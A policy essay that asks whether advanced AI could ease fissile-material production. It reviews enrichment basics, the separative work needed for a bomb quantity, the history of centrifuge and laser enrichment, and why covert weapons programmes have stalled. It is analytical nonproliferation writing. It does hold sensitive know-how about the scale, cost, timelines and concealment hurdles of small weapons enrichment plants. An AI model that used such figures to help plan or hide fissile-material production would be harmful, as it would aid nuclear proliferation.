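# Could advanced AI make the material for nuclear weapons easier to produce?

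## Why fissile material is the hard part of making a nuclear weapon

Nuclear weapons draw their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated their combined inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and every type of nuclear explosive needs it (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*).

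In practice, fissile material means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, so a state that wants them has to build industrial plants, which have been slow, expensive and hard to hide. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons, and why people now ask whether advanced AI could find an easier way to make the material.

### Uranium and plutonium

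Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ only in their number of neutrons. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, which prevents an explosive chain reaction.

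Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need fuel with between 3.5% and 5% uranium-235, according to World Nuclear News, in *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes around the world, classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%.

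Uranium is hard to enrich because its two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. They differ in mass by a little over 1%, and today's standard machine, the gas centrifuge, uses that difference to separate them by spinning uranium gas very fast. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US science advocacy group, describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. According to the guide, operators can also reconfigure a plant that makes reactor fuel to make highly enriched uranium (HEU).

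Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction much as uranium-235 does. Operators then have to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. This is easier in principle than enrichment, because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated chemically. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), judges reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment. A plutonium programme also needs a reactor. A better process that makes fissile material easier to get is therefore more likely to be one for enriching uranium.

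The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (HEU), 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. These are accounting thresholds that allow for manufacturing losses, and they do not describe any particular weapon.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimated in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities. But nearly all fissile material is under guard, and only 22 countries hold a kilogram or more of HEU or separated plutonium, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear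 Terrorism* (2024). Anyone outside that group who wants the material has to make, buy or steal it.

### What three physicists could do without it

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how far newcomers could get in designing a nuclear weapon from public knowledge. It asked young physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a "credible" weapon without access to classified information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials at the time worried about which unnamed "Nth country" would get the bomb next. The laboratory's overseers communicated with the physicists only in writing, because they feared their facial expressions might give something away. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, has released the surviving records of the project.

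The physicists succeeded. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the project's report, told them that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang". Three physicists took part at one time or another, and the design took about three person-years of work over roughly three calendar years.

A less famous appendix in the same records estimates what the imaginary country would have to spend, and lists plutonium production as the major expense. A typical estimate was $60 million to build the plants, in dollars of the time, and about $10 million a year to run them, including salaries for several hundred people. The design work, by comparison, took three physicists working part-time.

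The experiment tested only design, since nobody built the device, and it was a single trial. When an audience asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these came from the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use a laboratory's computers and, unlike the scientists of the 1940s, knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Still, the result is good evidence for the narrower claim that keeping designs secret will not by itself stop a country with good physicists and enough time.

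Specialists now reach a similar judgement about terrorists and other non-state groups. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Lackner and Kara (2025) conclude that access to nuclear material is the main bottleneck. They think such a group probably couldn't build a modern weapon, but might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, also identifies the bottleneck as "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge" in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026).

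These two sources are closer to one opinion than two, because both grew out of the same 2025 workshops, which the Forum funded. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, had already found that acquiring enough HEU is the hardest step in building a crude device. That finding is only partly independent of the VCDNP paper, since both base the point about crude devices on the same 2006 article by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier. Still, no one in this literature seems to argue the reverse, that the material is easy to obtain and the design is hard.

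The VCDNP and Forum reports analyse the theft of existing, guarded fissile material because, as the National Academies put it, building and running production plants is outside the reach of non-state actors. That judgement applies to present technology. For states, the problem has always been production, so a much cheaper process would affect their decisions first. If it were cheap enough, it could eventually weaken the assumption that non-state actors can't produce the material themselves.

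### How small a weapons plant can be

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of units a job takes depends on how much product one wants and on the concentration of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste. It does not depend on the machine, so the SWU is useful for comparing plants of any kind. A better process can make each unit cheaper, or do it in less space or with less electricity, but it cannot reduce the number of units a given job takes.

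According to Holdren, producing a kilogram of weapon-grade highly enriched uranium (HEU) from natural uranium takes about 200 separative work units (SWU). Twenty-five kilograms, close to a significant quantity, therefore takes about 5,000 SWU. Reactor fuel takes only about 7 SWU per kilogram, but fuel plants are big because they have to produce so much of it. A large power reactor uses some 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which requires about 146,000 SWU.

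The only commercial enrichment plant in the United States, in Eunice, New Mexico, has a capacity of 4.3 million SWU a year, according to its owner Urenco (2026), and covers about a third of the country's demand. On paper, a plant with 1/860 of that capacity, or 5,000 SWU a year, could produce one bomb's worth of HEU a year.

Iran shows that the gap also exists at a smaller scale. Before the American strikes of June 2025, estimates of the country's total enrichment capacity ranged from 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. As Holdren observes, that was too little to fuel Iran's single power reactor, but it was enough, in theory, for at least a dozen 25-kilogram lots of weapon-grade HEU.

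The ratio compares capacity, and cost and floor space need not shrink in proportion. Urenco has put more than $5 billion into Eunice since 2006. Dividing that by 860 gives about $6 million, but this is not a reliable estimate of the price of a small secret plant, because the costs of developing the machines, learning to manufacture them and preparing the uranium do not fall in proportion to the plant's size. However, a weapons programme does not have to sell enrichment at a price that power companies will pay, as Eunice does. A process far too inefficient for the fuel market might still serve a government that wanted 25 kilograms a year and did not much mind the cost.

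### Five barriers

"Hard to build" covers several difficulties, including material, equipment, know-how, time and concealment. A new process could ease one of them without easing the others.

Material here means the uranium that goes into the plant. The IAEA counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity. Even a process that left no uranium-235 in the waste would need about three and a half tonnes to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235, because natural uranium contains only 0.7% of it. This barrier may be low for a state with its own mines, since uranium is not rare. But under the usual agreements for safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspection and accounting, a state must account for its uranium once it is pure enough to enrich, and must report exports and imports of less refined uranium.

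The equipment barrier is partly technical and partly legal. Supplier countries coordinate their export rules through two groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Both keep a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear plants, which members export only if the resulting material comes under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lists dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a weapons programme. These lists depend on their drafters' knowledge of what an enrichment plant needs, and a new process might need different items.

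Some know-how can't be written down. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work, usually alongside others who already can. Briefing officials after the Nth Country Experiment, Frank mocked the post-war belief that the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but understanding is much harder to transfer. He was talking about weapons, but the point applies at least as well to a plant that has to run for months. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* (2026), an article from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, still lists highly specialised expertise among the obstacles to a covert programme, though it otherwise warns about how much newer methods could make easier.

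Time here means the lead time from the decision to build to the first useful output. In June 2026 Urenco announced a new plant at Eunice, using a centrifuge technology it has run for decades. It plans to begin construction in 2029, start production with the first machines in 2032 and install the last by 2036. A smaller expansion inside the existing plant is much quicker. World Nuclear News reports that installation began in 2025 and should finish in early 2027. The difference suggests that much of the delay comes from the site, the buildings and the approvals, and less from the enrichment process itself. A government in a hurry could skip the commercial approvals, but it would lack Urenco's suppliers and trained staff.

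Anyone making fissile material in secret must also evade inspectors and intelligence agencies. Inspectors check that declared uranium is where it should be and look for plants that a state has not declared. Intelligence agencies watch for signatures, the observable signs of a programme, such as purchases, buildings, power use or traces of material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although in each case the weapons programme came to light or the government gave it up before it had a bomb. The stronger system that followed has no known major failures, but a programme that nobody found would not appear in the record.

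A plant that takes six years to build has to stay hidden for six years, unless its owner is willing to face the consequences of discovery. A process with a shorter lead time would be easier to hide even if the building looked the same, and one that needed a smaller building would make a long lead time less risky for the owner.

Of the five requirements, better design could most obviously reduce the equipment needed, by replacing a machine with a simpler or more productive one. It can do little about material, because only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. A new process might require less know-how because it is easier to run, or more because nobody has ever run it. It is hardest to judge by reasoning alone whether the time needed and the difficulty of concealment would fall along with equipment.

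## From gaseous diffusion to the gas centrifuge, 1942 to the 1980s

Engineers have already made uranium enrichment much cheaper once. From the 1950s onwards, the gas centrifuge began to replace gaseous diffusion, one of the methods behind the Hiroshima bomb. Centrifuges needed far less space and electricity for the same amount of enrichment. The number of nuclear-armed states did not climb steeply afterwards, which suggests that cheap equipment alone is not enough to spread nuclear weapons.

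### The plants at Oak Ridge

In gaseous diffusion, pumps push gaseous uranium through a porous barrier. Molecules that contain uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they pass through slightly more easily. One pass changes the mixture very little, so a plant repeats the step thousands of times, and the pumping takes a great deal of power.

The United States built the first big plant of this kind, K-25, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as part of the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to make the bomb. When construction began in June 1943, the engineers had not finished designing the process, and nobody knew whether what worked in the laboratory would work in a plant that size. Construction ended in early 1945. The plant cost $500 million and employed 12,000 people, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. Planners had laid out the town of Oak Ridge for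 13,000 residents, but by the summer of 1944 it had 50,000. The National Park Service's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* records that K-25 covered 44 acres and was the largest building in the world at the time.

Two other enrichment plants ran nearby, using different methods. The uranium work at Oak Ridge took 63% of the Manhattan Project's budget and three-quarters of its workers, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, at $74 million of the project's $1.89 billion, or about 4%. The imaginary budget in the Nth Country Experiment, with its expensive plants and cheap designers, therefore had a real precedent. Even with this spending, the United States had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb by August 1945 and would not have had enough for another until January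 1946, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate how much electricity Oak Ridge used. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project's district office, wrote in 1987 that it had consumed one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States, and a Department of Energy booklet repeated the figure. *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, an American Physical Society article, checked the figure against wartime records and found it "grossly in error".

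### The centrifuge

In a gas centrifuge, the spinning drives the heavier molecules towards the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine separates only a little and feeds the next. Centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion does because they don't have to force the gas through a barrier at every step. The machines are also small, so a plant only has to be as large as its purpose requires.

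The idea of the gas centrifuge was already familiar during the war, but engineers could not yet make a machine run reliably at the necessary speed. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes how Soviet work continued after 1945 with the help of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, who helped solve the reliability problem. When the Soviet Union released him in 1956, American intelligence agents intercepted him and eventually persuaded him to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. That work led to a new generation of machines in the United States and in the countries behind Urenco, the European enrichment company. But the United States already owned huge diffusion plants, and it kept enriching uranium only by diffusion during the Cold War.

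The improvement came from better engineering of a known principle and required no new physics, so it is a reasonable precedent for asking what better design could do again.

### Kemp's case that the barrier has already fallen

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a much-discussed study in the journal *International Security*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could catch. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had advised the State Department on nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states.

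His evidence is mostly historical. He examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he put the number of programmes at 21 and said the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology was once a real barrier, but that it "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s". This happened because the basic machine stayed the same while ordinary factories and engineers around the world got better.

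*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of gaseous diffusion with the gas centrifuge. The K-25 gaseous diffusion plant had 12,000 workers and covered 44 acres, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

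Brookings multiplies wartime costs by a little over eleven to convert them to 1990s prices, which puts K-25 at about $5.7 billion, or nearly 300 times Kemp's $20 million. K-25 was the first plant of its kind, was built quickly, and later supplied a superpower's arsenal and power stations, whereas Kemp's plant makes enough material for one bomb a year. Much of the gap is therefore due to scale, and the rest to the centrifuge being a better machine. Kemp's figure is also about three times the crude estimate of $6 million from scaling down Urenco's plant in New Mexico.

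About two-thirds of the twenty countries that Kemp studied acquired centrifuges with few resources or without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, says fourteen did so "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen managed without outside help and several others could have. The two counts may measure different things, because a country can use few resources and still take some foreign advice.

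Success here means getting centrifuges, not making HEU or a weapon, so the list of independent developers includes Italy and Sweden. Both were industrial economies with good universities and precision manufacturers. Kemp extends the result to "many or most of today's developing countries", which assumes that the relevant skills have since become common. This is plausible for machining and engineering. It is much harder to know whether the ability to manage a long research project has spread in the same way, and Kemp's critics concentrate on that.

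Kemp would keep export controls. Nextgov reports that he thinks they still hold back high-performance centrifuges and routes to fissile material that do not use centrifuges, a category that would include any new process. Jenkins adds that controls force a government to develop its own machines and spend time fixing what goes wrong. But Kemp thinks such delays cannot keep a capable state from the bomb for long, and that governments should therefore address the reasons why states want nuclear weapons, mainly fear of enemies and the pursuit of status. He told MIT News that security ultimately depends on "the difficult business of politics".

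### Knowledge that does not travel on paper

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) had earlier argued, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They drew on the historical record and on designers' own recollections. If every designer stopped work and trained no successor, they wrote, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

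Dennis describes other cases that support the same conclusion. In the 1930s physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but laboratories elsewhere often couldn't build one until they hired somebody from Berkeley. The Soviet Union had documents on the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years to build its own, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. The Livermore laboratory, which would later run the Nth Country Experiment, had full access to the secrets of Los Alamos when it opened in 1952, but its first two tests failed, and one was too weak to destroy the test tower.

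The Livermore designers were trying something new, so their failures are a poor guide to how a cautious beginner would do. The Soviet bomb worked, so that case is better evidence of delay than of prevention. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", which makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably does not stop it.

One of Dennis's examples suggests that fissile material is not the whole problem, and that a state that has it may still have years of work ahead. If press reports are right, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough HEU for two weapons in 1982, and Dennis judges that this made very little difference to Pakistan's pace. The evidence is thin, because the reports rest on accounts by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer, who had his own reasons for telling the story.

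Most of these cases concern the design and assembly of bombs, while Kemp writes about enriching uranium. Zippe's career is more relevant, and both sides can use it. The Americans got the Soviet centrifuge through Zippe, who had worked on it. But if Kemp's history is right, more than a dozen countries later developed centrifuges largely on their own, and they can't all have had help from someone with Zippe's experience.

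Dennis also explains how tacit knowledge can lose its importance. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way to copy DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Kemp is in effect claiming that something similar has happened to precision engineering, and people now ask whether AI could supply some of the remaining skill. Using better tools still takes skill, but more people have that skill.

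### Programmes that bought the technology and stalled

Khan's dealings are the best-documented example of what happens when centrifuge technology spreads. He worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, took centrifuge plans home to Pakistan, and later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One would expect this to have saved all four countries a lot of time.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that acquiring a foreign design often slowed a country's centrifuge program. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete, partly wrong, and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine of its own to pursue the stolen one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years, against an average of two for countries that developed a simple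 centrifuge at home. Some of the four extra years may reflect Pakistan's weak industry in the 1970s rather than Khan's plans, and a comparison of averages can't separate the two. Still, the figures are consistent with the views of both Kemp and his critics. Tacit knowledge is a large obstacle for someone copying another country's complicated machine and a smaller one for engineers who learn by developing their own.

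Libya made little progress. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant, and it also received blueprints for a bomb. According to Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Libya gave up the programme in 2003, and inspectors who came to collect the equipment found much of it still in the original packing crates. At a 2017 seminar summarised by the VCDNP, the political scientist Malfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote a history of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, said that almost every Libyan initiative lost momentum because the government couldn't find the people it needed, though officials believed they were five years from a bomb. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, says that Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled much of the state to rule without rivals. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the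 programme mainly as something to bargain away. If so, Libya's failure is weak evidence about what a determined government could do with the same equipment.

Montgomery considers the centrifuge's spread a net success for nonproliferation, partly because Khan's customers all used the same parts, which made them easier for intelligence agencies to trace. In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) had already found that Iran, North Korea and Libya could not cut their development times significantly. Over a longer period, this assessment looks too optimistic. Pakistan has the bomb, and of Khan's customers, only Libya stopped. North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006 using plutonium, but by about 2009 it was probably making its own centrifuges from one of Khan's better designs. Iran began with a poor centrifuge and had still built up a large enrichment capacity by 2025.

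### Why later programmes did worse

The political scientist Jacques Hymans counts seventeen "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, meaning those with a clear commitment from the top of government. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about seventeen years. This pattern is hard to explain if technology decides the outcome, because the equipment was getting easier to make over the same decades.

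He considers several explanations for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, cannot explain most of it, because the treaty's inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown began well before that. Money does not explain the failures either, since the states that failed were richer per head when they started than the states that succeeded, at $5,520 against $3,773 in 1990 dollars. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no HEU, which shows that a badly run government can spend far more than Kemp's $20 million estimate of what a plant might cost and still fail to get one.

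Hymans attributes the slowdown to management. He argues that the early projects worked because scientists and engineers could make their own technical decisions, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Many later projects belonged to governments that revolved around one man, where officials could interfere at will and loyalty mattered more than competence. China also fits the argument. It was poor and in turmoil, but the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from politics, and they tested a bomb in 1964 after nine years.

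Braut-Hegghammer agrees about weak institutions, but in the VCDNP summary she suggests that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans thinks this unlikely, because the invasion was very much in character for Saddam, who had largely lost faith in his scientists by then. Nobody can settle this dispute, but if she is right, one of the most expensive failures on Hymans's list was slowly heading for success when the war interrupted it.

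His numbers can also be read more simply. By the 1970s most of the countries with strong industries and well-run ministries either had the bomb or had decided against it. Those still trying were, on the whole, less capable, so the slowdown does not show that bombs became harder to make. Kemp accepts part of this, telling MIT News that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. He expects a lack of this know-how to stop only "a small subset" of future attempts, whereas Hymans expects it to stop or delay most of them. Ten cases since 1970 are too few to choose between these views with much confidence.

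### Why there are still only nine

Most countries without nuclear weapons never fully tried to build them. Hymans lists seventeen governments, out of nearly two hundred, that made a serious attempt. Ten succeeded, and nine have nuclear weapons today because South Africa later gave up its own.

Kemp's argument about motives is strongest here. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored the idea but went no further because they had no clear reason to continue. Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further and then stopped. Dalton (2026) credits the United States, often working with the Soviet Union, for building international institutions, strengthening alliances and passing domestic laws that discouraged other states. Kemp points to the trade and security ties that a government would put at risk by seeking the bomb. Hymans thinks few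 leaders want the bomb because it is useless for almost all military purposes. These explanations overlap, and no one has worked out how much each contributed.

The treaty's record is good, though not quite as good as Jenkins suggests. In 2014 he counted nine states known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and said all but Iraq and Syria had stopped, by choice or persuasion, well short of a weapon. He can't have included North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

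Only nine states have nuclear weapons, apparently because capable states mostly did not want the bomb enough and several states that did want it were badly organised. The difficulty of enrichment has probably not been the deciding factor since the 1980s, at least for industrial countries.

A still cheaper process could matter, though, because what a government wants depends partly on the price. A leader who faces a billion-dollar project, ten years of work and a fair chance of discovery may decide that the bomb isn't worth it, and historians will record a lack of motive. The same leader might decide differently if the project took two years and cost little. It is somewhat reassuring that the centrifuge lowered the price without setting off a rush for the bomb, but alliances were strong then and the treaty was gaining members. Dalton reports that some officials, politicians and analysts in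 Washington, and in allied capitals such as Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw, are again promoting "friendly" proliferation. If one of those allied governments decided to build a bomb, the technical barrier would not delay it for very long.

Most of what restrains states does not apply to terrorist groups. A group that wants to destroy a city has no alliance or export trade to lose and no treaty obligations. Only its inability to do the work holds it back, and Hymans is confident that this is enough. He argues that governments with a billion dollars have failed, so the idea that terrorists could build a bomb entirely by themselves is "a fantasy".

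Kemp's small plant weakens that argument, because a few dozen technicians and $20 million are not obviously beyond a rich and disciplined organisation. But his estimate assumes conditions that a state can provide. The builders need tonnes of uranium, access to workshops, and a place where they can fail repeatedly for a couple of years without being raided by the police. A government can supply all of this on its own territory, and it can negotiate if foreigners find the plant. A group would need a government's protection, or a process so much simpler than the centrifuge that it could manage without that protection. No such process is known. If one appeared, the political restraints that have worked on Sweden or Japan would do little to stop such a group.

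## Shortcuts that were tried and did not work, 1950s to 2004

The centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion, but several other attempts to avoid the cost of fissile material failed. From the 1970s, American and French laboratories spent billions of dollars trying to separate uranium isotopes with lasers, and scientists in Iraq, South Korea and Iran worked on the same idea without telling inspectors. The US government also funded research on weapons that would need no fissile material. By 2004, none of this work had led to a production plant or a bomb.

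The failures had different causes. Laser enrichment was physically sound but too expensive and unreliable, though engineers with better tools might one day fix those problems. The physics claimed for the so-called hafnium bomb was almost certainly wrong, so better engineering would not make the bomb work.

### How light can tell isotopes apart

An atom absorbs only certain colours of light, because its electrons can have only certain energies. The nucleus slightly affects those energies, so uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colours. An ordinary lamp emits too wide a range of colours to exploit the difference, but a laser can produce a colour pure enough to affect one isotope and leave the other almost untouched.

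Enrichment that works this way is called laser isotope separation. Diffusion plants and centrifuges repeat a small step many times, whereas light can in principle pick out the wanted isotope directly. In the 1990s, French developers hoped to do in a single stage what took a diffusion plant 1,400. They expected a laser plant to be about a tenth the size and to enrich uranium at about half the cost.

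Laser enrichment has two main versions. In the atomic-vapour method, operators heat uranium metal until it gives off a vapour of single atoms. A laser knocks an electron off the uranium-235 atoms, giving them an electric charge, and charged plates collect them. The molecular method starts with a gaseous uranium compound. The laser gives energy to the molecules that contain uranium-235, and they then behave differently enough from the rest to be separated.

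Each version has a drawback. Hot uranium metal is unpleasant to work with, and the rest of the nuclear industry mostly handles uranium in other forms. Molecules are easier to supply, but they absorb light in a more complicated way than single atoms, which makes it harder to excite only the right ones.

### The American programme

In the late 1970s the US government funded three rival enrichment processes. The Livermore laboratory had an atomic-vapour laser method, Los Alamos had a molecular laser method, and the company TRW had a process that used electromagnetic fields in a plasma. According to the National Academies, the oil company Exxon pursued both laser methods independently until it withdrew in 1981. After a review in the early 1980s the government dropped the molecular and plasma processes, and in 1985 it chose Livermore's.

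Six years later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Uranium Enrichment* (1991) that independent experts expected the programme's planned demonstration to succeed. But the GAO also found that the demonstration would not provide the cost figures needed for a full evaluation by the end of 1992, because some technical issues were still open.

The work at Livermore was then on standby for two years. In July 1994 the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which had taken over the government's enrichment business, approved further development, and Livermore had a pilot plant by 1997, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government privatised USEC in 1998. Less than a year later, on 9 June 1999, the company's board voted to suspend the project.

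By then the laboratory had been developing the process, known as AVLIS, for 26 years. Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999) reports that the federal government had spent $1.8 billion on it and USEC another $100 million. The decision threatened about 500 jobs, 200 held by Livermore employees and the rest by contractors' workers.

J. William Bennett, a vice president of USEC, said recent test runs had revealed problems. Fixing them would take at least another year and raise the cost of a commercial plant above the previous estimate of $2.5 billion. Even then, given the trend in enrichment prices, he expected "too low a rate of return on investment for the risk involved".

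The physics was probably sound, since neither the programme's leader nor the company that cancelled it said the method couldn't work. Bruce Warner, who led the programme at Livermore, admitted to "a bumpy road" but insisted that there were no show stoppers and that "it works." He had just lost his project and had reason to defend it, but a spokeswoman for USEC, the company that had cancelled it, did not contradict him: "We're not saying that the technology won't work." Livermore had also demonstrated the method on nuclear material for national security purposes in the early 1990s.

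Ownership mattered too. The government had supported the process for a quarter of a century without a commercial return, but USEC, a newly private company, gave it up within a year. USEC turned instead to SILEX, an Australian laser process that it thought would be simpler and cheaper, partly because SILEX uses a uranium compound that the industry already handles.

### The French programme

France had a similar programme, SILVA, which also used atomic vapour. From 1985, France concentrated its enrichment research on SILVA. Alexandre and Quaegebeur (2009), in *Laser processes*, record that it reached pilot-plant scale, while a second French process, which used molecules, never got beyond laboratory scale.

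The French had a strong reason to replace their diffusion plant at Tricastin, in the south. At full capacity, it could use the output of three of the four nuclear reactors on the same site. AREVA, the state-controlled company that owned the plant, expected rising electricity prices to make it unprofitable and wanted a replacement by about 2012 to 2015.

In early 2000 the French atomic energy commission and the fuel company COGEMA, by then the intended operator of a laser plant, asked three outsiders to compare the SILVA laser process with the centrifuge. They were Hubert Curien, a former research minister, and two research directors at large industrial firms. In July they reported that the centrifuge was cheaper, less risky and quicker to bring into industrial use. France finished the experiments already under way, to prove that SILVA was scientifically feasible, and looked for a centrifuge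 supplier.

AREVA's *Alternatives et solutions*, prepared for a public consultation on the replacement plant, acknowledges that SILVA had been shown to enrich uranium. But it says that no technology or material available then, or foreseeable in the next twenty years, could solve the process's technical problems at market prices. AREVA was defending a decision it had already made, so it may have exaggerated. Still, that decision meant buying machines from its competitor Urenco, under a deal signed in November 2003, which AREVA would hardly have done if its own process had been nearly finished.

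The French programme, SILVA, cost about as much per year as the American one. In the mid-1990s it cost about 427 million francs a year, or some €65 million. In a parliamentary question of March 2004, the deputy Pascal Terrasse, drawing on a report by the national audit court, gave its cost over fifteen years and complained that it had led to no industrial use. The Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 36652* gives the figure as 1.1 million euros, which must be a slip for 1.1 billion, given the annual cost.

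The developers failed partly because their competition changed. They had promised a plant smaller and cheaper than a diffusion plant, and they may well have been able to build one. But by 2000 they had to beat the centrifuge, which had kept improving while they worked. Any new enrichment process faces the same difficulty today, because the centrifuge is the standard for price and speed of construction.

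USEC and AREVA wanted to sell reactor fuel by the tonne, at a profit, for decades. A weapons programme does not have to do that, so the commercial failures are weak evidence about whether lasers could serve a small weapons programme. The secret work of the same period is better evidence.

### Undeclared laser work in Iraq, Iran and South Korea

Iraq had a small laser enrichment effort in the 1980s, which inspectors learned about after the 1991 Gulf War. It was never one of the country's main routes to the bomb. The IAEA's reports on Iran and South Korea show in much more detail what such a project can achieve.

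Iran tried the longest. The IAEA (2004) established that it signed laser enrichment contracts with four foreign suppliers between 1975 and 1998. Some of the equipment from the first two contracts never worked properly, and some never arrived. The third contract provided laboratories at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre, where Iran ran tests from 1993 to 2000. The fourth led to a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, a village outside Tehran, where Iran ran experiments in December 2002 and January 2003.

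The Tehran laboratories enriched uranium to a best average of 8% uranium-235 and a peak of 13%, well above what a power reactor needs. But Iran collected only milligrams from the roughly half a kilogram of uranium it vaporised. It declared enrichment at Lashkar Ab'ad to 0.8%, barely above natural uranium.

Until 1994, the IAEA found, the main equipment in Tehran "operated fairly well". That year the foreign scientists completed their work. Laboratory notebooks support Iran's statement that it never separated isotopes successfully there again, because one part or another kept failing. The Iranians had the same equipment as before and six more years to practise, which suggests that the skill of keeping a delicate system running left with the foreign scientists. This case adds evidence from enrichment itself to the previous section's evidence for tacit knowledge, which came mostly from bomb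 design.

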